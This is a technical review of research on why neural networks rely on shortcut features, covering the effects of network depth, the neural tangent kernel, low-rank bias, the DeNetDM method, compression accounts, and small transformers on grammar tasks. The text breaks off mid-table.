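If ŷ is 0 or 1, reliance runs from −1 for a network that uses only the core feature to +1 for one that uses only the shortcut. (With decisions of −1 and +1, the formula would give twice that range.)

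The formula for reliance simplifies because the two features point to the same label on half of the probes, and these probes cancel out. Reliance is therefore the share of conflicting probes on which the network follows the shortcut, minus the share on which it follows the core feature. In the depth experiment, the optimal classifier follows the shortcut on about 16% of conflicting probes and the core feature on 84%, so its reliance is about −0.67. Each 0.1 of shortcut bias means the network follows the shortcut on another 5% of the conflicting probes.

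A network can therefore have a large shortcut bias and still use the core feature more often. Hermann and colleagues report a bias of 0.53 for one network that they illustrate. At the settings of the depth experiment, a network with that bias would follow the shortcut on about 43% of conflicting probes. Ordinary accuracy would hardly reveal this reliance on the shortcut, since a network that used only the shortcut would still be right on 85% of ordinary examples.

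### Effects of depth and nonlinear units

The networks were multi-layer perceptrons, in which every unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer. The default network had 8 layers of 128 units and trained for 100 epochs. Hermann and colleagues averaged each result over ten runs.

They first kept this architecture fixed and varied the shortcut. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, the networks could rely more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. The pattern also held when the correlation between the features was 0.4 or 0.8.

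The depth experiment trained networks over a grid of depths and widths, with the shortcut fixed at 64-fold amplification and a predictivity of 0.85. Shortcut bias increased with depth. The paper draws no conclusion about the effect of width.

Another experiment compared three types of hidden unit in networks with 2 layers of 128 units. Linear units output a weighted sum of their inputs, ReLU units replace negative sums with zero, and tanh units squeeze the sum into the range from −1 to 1. Both features had a predictivity of 0.9, and the shortcut was 32 times as available as the other feature. The ReLU and tanh networks had a larger shortcut bias than the linear one. Linear networks with a single hidden layer were relatively unbiased, but ReLU and tanh networks of that depth were already biased, so greater depth strengthens a bias that shallow nonlinear networks already have.

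A linear model can undo amplification by giving the weaker feature a larger weight. If it trains to convergence with squared error, its predictions don't depend on how the features are scaled. But scaling does affect how fast it learns each feature. Gradient descent changes a feature's contribution at a rate proportional to the square of its amplification, so the model initially learns a feature amplified 64 times about 4,096 times as fast as it would without amplification.

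In the depth experiment, both features were linear functions of the inputs, so the optimal classifier needed no hidden layers. Extra layers could do harm but could not help. They may help with photographs, where detecting a bird's shape takes several layers of processing.

Hermann and colleagues did make the core feature harder to extract in a separate experiment on what they call nesting. They passed it through a stack of random tanh layers before adding it to the inputs, and amplified both features equally. The networks preferred the shortcut, which had not gone through the stack. The experiment varied the shortcut's predictivity and the number of tanh layers, but apparently not the network's own depth. Varying the network's depth as well would test its effect better, because a deeper network might recover a core feature that a shallow one can't.

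### Depth or the number of weights

Adding layers at a fixed width also adds weights, so a rise in bias with depth could in principle be an effect of parameter count. Each extra layer of 128 units adds 128² = 16,384 weights. With 100 inputs, one output and L hidden layers of width H, the total is

weights = 100H + (L − 1)H² + H,

leaving out the bias terms, the constants that each unit adds to its sum. The default network therefore has 12,800 + 114,688 + 128 = 127,616 weights. A network with 2 hidden layers has the same number if H² + 101H = 127,616, which gives a width of about 310.

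| Hidden layers × width | Weights |
|---|---|
| 2 × 128 | 29,312 |
| 2 × 256 | 91,392 |
| 2 × 310 | 127,410 |
| 8 × 128 | 127,616 |
| 2 × 512 | 313,856 |

If the 8-layer network were more biased than the 2-layer network of width 310, the number of weights could not explain the difference. Hermann and colleagues report no such matched comparison. A grid of depths and widths can come close to one without including width 310, because a 2-layer network has fewer weights than the default network at width 256 and more at width 512. If both 2-layer networks were less biased than the default, depth would be the better explanation. But Hermann and colleagues claim only that bias rises with depth on a fixed dataset, which is weaker than claiming that depth matters independently of size.

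Other work gives some reason to expect the stronger claim to be true. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained multi-layer perceptrons to predict an easy and a hard feature through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one binary input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. A 4-layer network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature explained much more of the variation in its last hidden layer. This gap was somewhat larger in deeper networks, while width had little effect. Because the networks had to predict both features, the experiment measures how strongly a network represents each one. The more strongly represented feature may not be the one a network would rely on if a single output depended on both.

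Two studies that are not about shortcuts also found that depth and width have different effects. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), wider networks generalised better after training and deeper ones generalised worse. Depth had the same effect on random networks that fit the training data, which suggests that the architecture was responsible rather than the training method. *Identity Crisis* (2019) comes close to the matched pair that is missing here. It compares a linear network with three hidden layers of width 784 (2.5 million weights) to one with a single hidden layer of width 2,048 (3.2 million weights). The deeper network behaved less like a linear model with no hidden layers, despite having fewer weights.

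### The training schedule and the choice of data

Hermann and colleagues apparently trained networks of every depth for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, since they list one set of training defaults and mention no change for the depth experiment. With batches of 64 examples, each network received 5,000 weight updates. A deeper network may need a different learning rate or more updates to learn the weaker feature as well as a shallower one does. If so, its larger shortcut bias might shrink with longer training, much as the difference between the two sizes of RoBERTa on HANS shrank after the first epoch.

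Learning rate and training length can both affect how much a model relies on shortcuts. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that an easier shortcut slows the learning of the core feature, sometimes considerably even when the shortcut is only slightly simpler. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Barsbey, 2025) found that models trained with higher learning rates tended to be more robust to shortcuts. Neither result shows that the depth trend comes from the training schedule. To rule out the schedule as the cause, one could tune the learning rate separately for each depth and train until shortcut bias stopped changing.

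The depth experiment also used only one amount of data, 3,200 examples. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that a network moves from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature once it has enough data for the better predictions to justify the added complexity. Networks trained on partly synthetic data followed the predicted sequence. The argument applies less directly to the depth experiment, where both features are equally simple, but it suggests that the trend may change with 300,000 examples.

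The strength of the shortcut also matters, because a deeper network can't rely more on a shortcut than a shallow network that already relies on it completely. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), several features each predicted the label perfectly, and trained networks used only the simplest one. A network with a single hidden layer of 100 units gave essentially the same outputs after the researchers randomised all the more complex features.

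Later summaries tend to leave these conditions out. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), for example, describes the finding as a stronger shortcut bias in nonlinear models, particularly deeper ones. That is accurate, but the result for depth comes from one type of network, one pair of linear features and one level of amplification.

### Availability in pictures

Hermann and colleagues also tested availability on images, using a ResNet-18 with random starting weights. In their synthetic images, the shortcut was the colour of a circle and the core feature was the colour of a square. The network relied more on the circle as its area grew, up to five times that of the square. When the circle was four times as large, the network was biased towards it even when its colour was less predictive than the square's.

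The Waterbirds experiment used training sets of 1,200 pictures in which the bird always had a predictivity of 0.99, and varied how well the background predicted the label. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures where bird and background disagreed fell much further than an optimal classifier's would. The background was therefore more available than the bird. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or turning the background grey raised accuracy on these pictures. A similar experiment on CelebA, with "attractive" as the label and smiling as the other feature, also showed more reliance on smiling than its predictivity could justify.

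These results support the idea that availability matters outside the synthetic data, but they do not show whether the depth result holds there. The only deeper image model was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with only a new output layer trained. The image background also affected its accuracy, though pretraining helped. This model differed from the ResNet-18 in pretraining and training method as well as depth, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of depth.

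### The kernel theorems

Hermann and colleagues also use the neural tangent kernel to offer a mathematical explanation of why nonlinear networks favour available features. This kernel is a function that describes how much a training step on one input changes a network's output on another. In an extremely wide network, it stays almost constant during training, so learning becomes a form of regression that can be analysed exactly. Such a network builds its output from basic patterns, the kernel's eigenfunctions, and learns those with larger eigenvalues faster.

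The analysis covers networks with one hidden layer and assumes that examples of each class lie very close to the class's centre. For linear units, the kernel then has only one eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue, a weighted sum of the two features. For ReLU units, the kernel has two such eigenfunctions when part of it is replaced with a quadratic approximation, one a weighted sum and the other curved.

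To find out which feature matters more, they change the availability of one feature slightly and measure how far the learned function changes shape. With linear units, this change only multiplies the single pattern by a constant. The measure ignores overall scale, so both features have zero effect and the network has no availability bias. With ReLU units, the mixture of the two patterns changes. The first eight derivatives of the measure are the same for both features. The ninth differs, and its sign gives a rule. The network favours the more available feature when

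(α_s²μ_s² − α_c²μ_c²) × (α_s − α_c) > 0.

αμ is half the distance between the centres of the two classes along a feature in the network's inputs. A ReLU network therefore favours the feature along which the classes are further apart, whether that distance comes from predictivity or amplification.

If the shortcut is more available than the core feature, the second bracket is positive and the rule reduces to α_s/α_c > μ_c/μ_s. With the predictivities used in the depth experiment, the threshold is 1.28/1.04 ≈ 1.24, so a shortcut 1.1 times as available as the core feature would lose to it, and one 1.3 times as available would win. The table gives the threshold for other shortcuts when the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9.

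| Predictivity of the shortcut | μ_s | Amplification ratio needed to favour the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.28 | above 1.00 |
| 0.85 | 1.04 | above 1.24 |
| 0.70 | 0.52 | above 2.44 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | above 5.06 |

The 64-fold amplification in the depth experiment is far above all these thresholds, so by this rule the model would favour even a shortcut that was right 51% of the time. But the rule gives only the direction of the preference, not its size, so it can't predict the measured shortcut bias. Its assumptions also don't match the experiments well, because the class centres are 1.28 and 1.04 from zero and the examples spread around them with a standard deviation of 1, which is not small by comparison.

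The theorems compare linear and ReLU units in networks with one hidden layer. They explain why a nonlinear network can have a shortcut bias, but they don't prove that adding layers increases it. They also assume a very large width, so they can't show how the bias changes as a network of ordinary size becomes wider.

### Proofs from 2026

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that the small-spread assumption hides a shortcut bias in linear networks. They treat the training data as clusters, with most examples in clusters where the shortcut agrees with the label. Suppose that the centres of the clusters are at right angles to one another. After training with squared error, the weight on the direction of a cluster has the size

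πm / (v + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero and v is the average variance within clusters. If v is zero, this equals 1/m and the cluster's share has no effect. For m = 1 and v = 1, a cluster with 45% of the data has a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% has a weight of 0.05, a ratio of more than six to one. With v = 0.01, the ratio falls to about 1.2.

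This is consistent with the finding that linear networks are relatively unbiased, because Hermann and colleagues varied a feature's scale, while Lim and colleagues varied how many examples support it. Linear networks can correct for scale, but they still give more weight to directions with more examples. Lim and colleagues also found signs of the same tendency in a pretrained ResNet-18. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the labels the network tended to learn matched the quickly learned patterns of its kernel better than the true labels did.

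Their work also implies that adding layers to a very wide linear network multiplies the whole kernel, and therefore every eigenvalue, by the same constant. The deeper network learns faster, but it learns features in the same order and ends with the same function. Within this theory, a depth effect like the one in the synthetic experiment must come from nonlinear units or limited width.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a core feature that a linear model can't learn. The inputs are d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label depends on whether the first two differ (the XOR function). Neither of those two numbers alone predicts the label. The third number is the shortcut, and it matches the label except in a fraction λ of the examples.

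They prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer learns the shortcut first, at an exponential rate. Once the network classifies the ordinary examples with confidence, their loss is small and learning slows, while the core feature remains suppressed. If λ shrinks fast enough as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on counterexamples. This happens even with enough data that the network would learn XOR if there were no shortcut. The theorem holds over a wide range of widths, so adding units within that range does not prevent this failure. If λ stays constant, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns XOR and keeps the shortcut in a separate group of units.

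The XOR result covers only one depth, and in the linear result, extra layers don't affect which feature the network relies on, so neither explains the depth trend. One possible explanation is the argument in *DeNetDM* (2024) about the rank of a network's features.

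## The low-rank account of why depth might favour shortcuts

The low-rank account rests on two claims. Deeper networks tend towards solutions that use fewer independent directions, and shortcuts tend to need fewer directions than core features. *DeNetDM* combines these claims to argue that deeper networks learn shortcuts more readily. Proofs and experiments support the first claim well, but whether the second holds depends on the data, and the proof connecting them has serious gaps.

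### Rank and effective rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. If a layer has 100 outputs but rank 2, two numbers determine all 100. A product of matrices can't have a higher rank than the lowest-rank matrix in it, because later layers can't recover a direction that an earlier one removed.

Real layers usually shrink directions instead of removing them. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, therefore use effective rank. A matrix stretches each of its main directions by a factor called a singular value. If pᵢ is each singular value's share of their sum,

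effective rank = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The entropy of the singular values is zero when only one of them is nonzero and highest when they are all equal. Its exponential can be read as an effective number of directions, so two equal singular values, with the rest zero, give 2.

Suppose each layer multiplies one direction by 1 and another by 0.5.

| Layers | Combined factors | Effective number of directions |
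|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0.5 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 1 and 0.25 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 1 and 0.0625 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 1 and 0.0039 | 1.03 |

Every layer in this example has full rank, but eight layers together pass on little more than one direction. The example is extreme because all the layers shrink the same direction, but stacking random layers has a similar effect. Huh and colleagues proved that effective rank falls with depth in linear networks with random weights and infinite width. They also sampled 4,096 random weight settings in networks with 32 units per layer and found that deeper networks had lower effective rank with both linear and ReLU units.

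### Why training can lower the rank further

Huh and colleagues then trained linear networks of different depths on the same regression problem. Linear networks can compute the same functions at any depth, but the deeper ones ended with lower effective rank. The result held for several training algorithms. It also held when shallow networks started from the low-rank weights typical of a 32-layer network, since training raised their rank. Huh and colleagues conjecture that low-rank solutions take up a larger share of the possible weight settings in deeper networks.

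Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, give a more specific reason for classifiers. Take a product of L + 1 matrices, each with r equal singular values whose squares add up to 1. Each singular value is then 1/√r, and the size of the product, measured the same way, is

√r × (1/√r)^(L+1) = r^(−L/2).

With ten classes, the usual solution uses nine directions. A solution with only two produces outputs larger by a factor of 4.5^(L/2), which is 2.1 for L = 1, 20 for L = 4 and about 1,800 for L = 10. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, larger outputs make its predictions more confident and lower the loss. Low rank therefore becomes a more efficient way to reduce the loss as depth increases.

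Depth also matters early in training. For small weights and a special starting arrangement, Garrod and colleagues show that a singular value a of the whole network grows at a rate of about a^(2L/(L+1)). With L = 1, all singular values grow at the same percentage rate. If one singular value is twice as large as another, its percentage rate is 1.4 times as high with L = 3 and 1.7 times as high with L = 9. The gap between directions with large and small singular values therefore widens more in deeper networks. This could explain the depth trend that Hermann and colleagues found on synthetic data, where amplification gave the shortcut's direction a large head start. Garrod and colleagues did not study shortcuts, so the connection is untested.

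Width has the opposite effect in their theory, since random starting weights push wide networks towards higher rank. They tested both effects by adding ReLU layers to the end of a ResNet-20 and training it on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Effective rank fell as they added layers and generally rose as they widened those layers. Both changes add weights, so parameter count can't be what lowers the rank.

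Most image classifiers also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so every direction in the input can bypass the layer. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) proves that deep linear ResNets still favour low rank when trained with a penalty on large weights.

Low rank can help a network. Huh and colleagues replaced each layer of a small image classifier with several linear layers in a row, which does not change the functions it can compute. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10, rose from 57.0% to 63.5% with four linear layers in place of each original layer, but only to 61.5% with eight. On ImageNet, the gain fell from 1.8 points for the 8-layer AlexNet to 0.4 for ResNet-18, and there was no gain for ResNet-34 or deeper ResNets. A bias towards few directions helps when the task needs few, so it should favour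 a shortcut only if the core feature needs more directions than the shortcut does.

The effect of learning rate gives one reason to doubt that low rank leads to shortcuts. Galanti, Siegel and colleagues, in *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network*, found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger weight penalties all lower the rank of a network's weight matrices. If lower rank made networks rely more on shortcuts, higher learning rates should make them less robust, but Barsbey found that higher rates tended to make them more robust. The two papers studied different networks, so this comparison doesn't settle the question.

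### The two theorems in DeNetDM

The first theorem in *DeNetDM* compares two groups of training examples. In Coloured MNIST, most images of a given digit have the same colour, so colour is the shortcut and the digit's shape is the core feature. Aligned examples are those in which the colour matches the digit. Within a digit class, they hardly vary in colour, while the counterexamples vary a good deal. The theorem assumes that the core feature has the same distribution in both groups, that core feature and shortcut occupy separate directions, and that the data contain nothing else. Then

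rank(aligned examples) = rank(core) + rank(colours among them)

rank(counterexamples) = rank(core) + rank(all colours),

and the first can't exceed the second. It may equal it, though. With ten digits and ten colours, the aligned examples as a whole contain every colour that the counterexamples do. The theorem also concerns groups of examples, whereas a network has to choose between features. That colour has a lower rank than shape is a further assumption, which the paper justifies by the larger amount of information needed to describe a digit.

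The second theorem is about features. It assumes that several features all predict the label equally well, and as well as any feature could. If a feature has rank r, the probability that it survives to depth d is then at most of the order of

(effective rank of the network at depth d) × r^(−d).

On the low-rank account, deeper networks have fewer directions available for representing features. Suppose a shallow network has 30 directions and a deep one has 10. The shallow network can represent both a feature of rank 10 and one of rank 15, but the deep one can represent only the first. Keeping only part of a feature would make predictions worse, so training should keep whole features, starting with those of lowest rank.

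This proof is much weaker than the first. It assumes that the available rank shrinks with depth, which has been observed in trained nonlinear networks but not proved. It also treats each layer as removing directions at random, although training should tend to keep the useful ones. The counting argument is inconsistent too. Features of higher rank are more likely to survive according to the proof of one lemma, but less likely according to the next lemma.

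A simpler calculation does give the intended result. Suppose each layer removes 10% of the remaining directions at random, and a feature survives only if it loses none of its directions. A feature with one direction has a 0.9³ = 73% chance of surviving three layers and a 59% chance of surviving five. For a feature with three directions, the chances are 39% and 21%. The low-rank feature is therefore 1.9 times as likely to survive at depth 3 and 2.9 times as likely at depth 5. This calculation corrects the counting but still assumes that layers remove directions at random.

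Even if the proof is sound, the theorem assumes that all features predict the label perfectly, so it doesn't cover the usual case, where some training examples contradict the shortcut. In that case the core feature predicts the label better than the shortcut does, and the theorem doesn't describe how a network trades that advantage against rank. It also can't explain the depth trend on synthetic data, where the shortcut and the core feature each occupied exactly one direction. The growth of large singular values is a better candidate explanation for that trend.

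### Decodability in shallow and deep networks

*DeNetDM* measures decodability, or how accurately a linear classifier can read a feature from a network's last hidden layer with the network's weights fixed. In untrained multi-layer perceptrons with 3, 4 and 5 layers, both colour and digit became less decodable with depth, and digit decodability fell faster. Early in training, colour became easy to decode in both the 3-layer and 5-layer networks, while digit was more decodable in the 3-layer network.

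The researchers saw a similar difference between a 3-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-20 on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where most images of each object class have the same kind of corruption, such as blur or snow. But the trend did not hold across three ResNets, because the core feature, the object, was easier to decode with 32 layers than with 8. After 200 training steps, the object was 18.7% decodable in ResNet-8, 24.3% in ResNet-32 and 12.9% in ResNet-50, and guessing would give 10%. The corruption was about 99% decodable in all three.

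### Pairing a deep network with a shallow one

The debiasing method in *DeNetDM* uses a difference in network depth to separate the shortcut from the core feature. In the first stage, a deep and a shallow network both process each image, and a shared linear classifier receives the sum of their outputs. The two networks train together with an ordinary loss. The deep network learns to rely on the shortcut, and the shallow network then uses the core feature to reduce the remaining loss.

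A shallow network may be too limited to use the core feature well, so the second stage trains a new network of any depth. The new network trains alongside the deep network, whose weights are frozen, and also learns to imitate the shallow one. Training requires no group labels, but the researchers tuned the settings on a small balanced validation set that had them.

The table compares the result with ordinary training and with the best competing method that also trains without group labels. BAR contains photographs of six human actions, each usually in one kind of place, and BFFHQ contains faces in which age and gender mostly go together. In the first three rows, 1% of the training examples are counterexamples.

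| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best competitor | *DeNetDM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 50.3 | 78.4 | 85.2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 25.8 | 37.3 | 44.2 |
| BAR | 57.7 | 70.9 | 73.8 |
| BFFHQ | 56.7 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| CelebA | 47.0 | 76.8 | 81.0 |
| CivilComments | 58.6 | 70.3 | 68.3 |

All figures are accuracies in percent. The first two rows use balanced test sets, the next two use counterexamples, and CivilComments uses worst-group accuracy. The CelebA figure is for non-blond women, not blond men, so it isn't comparable with other CelebA results.

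The first stage is more relevant to the question of depth than these scores. When one network had 5 layers and the other had 3, the deeper one classified 1.9% of Coloured MNIST counterexamples correctly and the shallower one 83.2%. When both had 5 layers, the averages were 44.9% and 17.3%, and they varied widely between runs because either network could learn the shortcut.

The researchers also varied the number of weights, which Hermann and colleagues did not hold constant in their grid of depths and widths. When the two networks had about the same number of weights, the deep one got 11.9% of Coloured MNIST counterexamples right and the shallow one 83.1%. The gap was almost the same whichever network had more weights. This is the most direct evidence that depth has an effect separate from size.

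However, the effect is less regular than the theory predicts. A pair with 6 and 8 layers reached 69.6% accuracy on counterexamples, while a pair with 6 and 7 layers reached 80.4%, although a larger difference in depth should separate the features better. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, pairing a ResNet-50 with a ResNet-32 gave 30.9% accuracy, and pairing it with the shallower ResNet-8 gave only 20.3%.

The two networks also compete during training, so the experiment shows which one learns the shortcut when the other can learn the core feature. A small difference in how fast they learn colour might decide that, so the result doesn't imply that a deep network trained alone would rely on the shortcut much more than a shallow one trained alone. The second stage also produces fairly robust deep networks, so depth does not prevent a network from using the core feature.

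### Complete reliance at depths 1 and 2

Shallow networks can also ignore the core feature. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* tested this with features of controlled complexity. A simple feature separates the two classes with a single threshold. A "7-slab" feature places them in seven alternating bands along one direction, so a classifier needs six thresholds. In one dataset, the simple feature could predict the label with 95% accuracy, and each 7-slab feature could predict it perfectly.

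The researchers trained networks with one or two hidden layers of 100, 200 or 300 units. All six reached 94% to 95% test accuracy, about what the simple feature alone allows. Randomising that feature cut accuracy to 50%, so the networks had learned nothing useful from the complex features. Networks of the same sizes reached 100% when the simple feature was absent, so they were able to learn the complex ones.

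Rank explains this result poorly, because the simple feature and the 7-slab features each occupy a single input direction. They differ only in how complicated a function the network has to apply along that direction. The paper also proves a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and a 3-slab feature. With d inputs, the learned weights on the simple feature are larger than those on the slab feature by a factor of roughly √d.

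Low-rank solutions don't require many layers either. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) proved that when two-layer networks start with small weights, their features gather early in training around a few directions that don't depend on the hidden layer's size. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) treats low-rank weights as a consequence of the preference for simple features, whereas *DeNetDM* treats low rank as the cause of that preference. Shallow networks already have this preference, so depth can't be its origin.

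### Where a network loses the core feature

If depth removes the core feature, that feature should be hard to recover from the last hidden layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) provide a test in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*. They divided each of four image classifiers into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on data with a shortcut and the others on clean data. The datasets were Waterbirds, CelebA and CIFAR-10 with a digit added as a watermark. They then measured how much each set of blocks contributed to the extra errors on clean test images.

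Several blocks contributed. Earlier blocks mainly encoded the shortcut and later ones mainly lost the core feature, which fits the order that the low-rank account predicts. But where the shortcut was encoded depended heavily on its type. In a small vision transformer, the second and third blocks accounted for 80% of the encoding of the watermark. For gender in CelebA, the fifth block accounted for about 60% of the encoding in all four architectures. Gender evidently takes many layers to extract, so it is probably no simpler than hair colour, the core feature.

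Most of the loss of core features occurred in the last block, the final linear classifier, which accounted for 67% to 88% of the extra error, depending on the dataset and architecture. On Waterbirds, the shortcut raised ResNet-18's error from 2.1% to 18.2%. Training only the final classifier on clean data would have brought it down to about 7.4%, so the earlier layers must still have carried most of the information about the bird, even though the full network made little use of it.

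This is evidence against the idea that deep layers have no room for the core feature, at least in these networks. But they were pretrained, and may have kept features that a network trained from scratch would never learn. The experiment also compared blocks within a network, not networks of different depths.

### The amount of training data

The compression account of Marty and colleagues leaves rank out altogether. It treats learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. For N examples,

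total length = bits to describe the model + N × average bits to correct its predictions.

A shortcut takes few bits to describe but needs more corrections. The core feature takes more bits to describe but saves some on every example, so it gives the shorter total once

N > (extra bits to describe the core feature) / (bits saved per example).

Suppose the core feature takes 10,000 more bits to encode than the shortcut and predicts a binary label perfectly. If the shortcut is wrong in a fraction ν of examples, the core feature saves −ν log₂ ν − (1 − ν) log₂(1 − ν) bits per example, which is the binary entropy of ν.

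| Share of counterexamples | Bits saved per example | Examples needed | Counterexamples among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.081 | 124,000 | 1,240 |
| 5% | 0.286 | 35,000 | 1,750 |
| 15% | 0.610 | 16,400 | 2,460 |

The share of counterexamples varies by a factor of 15 here, but the number needed only doubles. That roughly agrees with the Redwood post's finding that the number of counterexamples matters more than their percentage.

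Marty and colleagues tested the theory on a version of Coloured MNIST with a choice between small and large digits. Across different settings, the amount of data at which networks changed features correlated at 0.976 with the predicted amount. As predicted, networks needed less data to change when colour was less reliable. But they changed gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. More data didn't always help, because with enough of it networks could switch from the digit to complicated watermarks that predicted the training labels better but would fail elsewhere.

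In this account, depth matters only through the model's description length. Marty and colleagues estimated that length from how quickly a network learns a feature, so it can differ between architectures. If deeper networks learn the digit more slowly, as the early decodability results suggest, they should need more data before they stop relying on colour. Depth would then have a large effect at some dataset sizes and no visible effect at others. That could explain why Pham and colleagues saw no effect of depth in ResNets trained from scratch on a dataset as small as Waterbirds. Nobody appears to have tested this by varying depth and dataset size together. The description length could also fall with depth when the core feature takes several steps to compute, as grammatical structure may in a transformer.

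## Small transformers choosing between a surface rule and the intended rule

In small transformers trained on grammar, brackets or arithmetic, adding layers often makes a model less likely to follow a shortcut. Hermann and colleagues found the opposite in simple networks on synthetic features, and the low-rank account also predicts the opposite. The difference is probably because the core feature in the transformer tasks takes more than one step to compute. In several experiments, the benefit stops or reverses after a few layers.

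### Two rules that fit the same training data

Most of these experiments use the design of Warstadt and colleagues' artificial tasks, without the added counterexamples. Every training example fits both a surface rule, which is the shortcut, and the intended rule, which uses the core feature. The two rules give different answers on the test examples, so the model's answers show which rule it tends towards when the training labels don't favor either.

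The most common task is question formation, turning a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb such as "does" to the front. The intended rule is to move the main clause's auxiliary, and the surface rule is to move the first auxiliary in the statement. The examples below are from *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024).

| | Training example | Test example |
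|---|---|---|
| Statement | My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. |
| First auxiliary moved | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? |
| Main auxiliary moved | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

A model that always moves the main auxiliary scores 100% on the test sentences, and one that always moves the first auxiliary scores 0%. A score in between means the model applies neither rule consistently.

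Two other tasks work the same way. In tense inflection, the model puts "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" into the present tense. The verb should agree with "zebra" ("smiles"), but under the surface rule it agrees with the nearest noun, "peacocks" ("smile"). In passivization, the model turns an active sentence into a passive one by moving the object to the front. The object is always the second noun in the training sentences, so moving the second noun works there. It fails on the test sentences, which have an extra noun before the verb.

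### Depth and parameter count in pretrained T5 models

Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, tested which feature of a transformer's architecture matters most for learning the intended rule. They used T5, which has one stack of layers to process the input and another to generate the output. The base model has 12 layers in each stack, a width of 768 and 220 million weights. They compared it with versions that differ in one feature, such as the number of layers or the width, all pretrained on about 34 billion words of web text.

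They fine-tuned each model on 100,000 ambiguous examples of question formation or passivization. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences generally reached 100% within 500 training steps, so they could not use it to decide when to stop training. Instead, they tested the model every 500 steps and averaged the results.

Mueller and Linzen fitted a line to accuracy against the number of weights, with both on the same scale. The slope was 0.70 when they changed the number of layers, 0.25 when they changed the size of the feed-forward part of each layer, and 0.13 when they changed the width. Adding weights through new layers therefore helped much more than adding them by making the model wider. For example, a model with 4 layers per stack has more weights than one with 12 layers and a width of 256. The two did about equally well on question formation, but the shallower one did significantly worse on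 passivization.

Parameter count still partly predicted accuracy. Across all the models, the rank correlation between the two was 0.51 to 0.58 on question formation and 0.43 to 0.75 on passivization, depending on how Mueller and Linzen scored the answers. Their conclusion that parameter count alone does not explain which rule a model learns is fair, although a correlation of 0.75 is not weak.

They also pretrained their own small models on either 5 million words of speech to children or 10 million words of Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of test sentences in which each model put the main auxiliary first, averaged over five fine-tuning runs.

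| Layers per stack × width | Weights | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 512 | 31M | 49 | 8 |
| 4 × 512 | 46M | 58 | 35 |
| 8 × 512 | 75M | 73 | 46 |
| 16 × 512 | 134M | 70 | 48 |
| 8 × 256 | 23M | 62 | 7 |
| 8 × 384 | 50M | 68 | 35 |
| 8 × 768 | 157M | 61 | 45 |
| 8 × 1,024 | 268M | 57 | 26 |

Extra layers helped up to 8 per stack and made little difference after that. Extra width helped up to 512 and then tended to hurt, so the largest model did much worse than one with less than a third of its weights. Models this wide may have had too little training text.

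Two of these models have nearly the same number of weights, but one has 8 layers and a width of 384, while the other has 4 layers and a width of 512. The deeper one scores 10 points higher after pretraining on speech to children, but they tie after pretraining on Wikipedia. Mueller and Linzen pretrained each model only once, so a 10-point difference is not strong evidence.

The training text mattered at least as much as depth. The 8 × 512 model reached 73% after training on 5 million words of speech to children, but only 27% after training on 100 million words of Wikipedia. Simple sentences may make it easier to learn how words group into phrases.

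### Depth at a fixed number of weights

Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) separated depth from size more carefully in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*. They built three families of models, with 41, 134 and 374 million weights. Within each family, they offset the weights added by extra layers by shrinking the feed-forward part of every layer, and left the width of the word vectors and the attention unchanged. In the 134-million family, the feed-forward part shrank from about 36,000 units in the one-layer model to 128 in the 32-layer model.

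They pretrained every model on about 131 billion tokens of web text and fine-tuned it on four tasks. Only the passivization task tests whether a model follows a surface rule or the intended one. The others test whether a model can combine familiar pieces in new ways. In COGS, for instance, the model translates sentences into a formal notation for their meaning, and a noun that appeared only as a subject in training may appear as an object in the test. The table gives the percentage of test outputs that were entirely correct.

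| Layers | Passivization, 41M | Passivization, 134M | Passivization, 374M | COGS, 374M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.5 |
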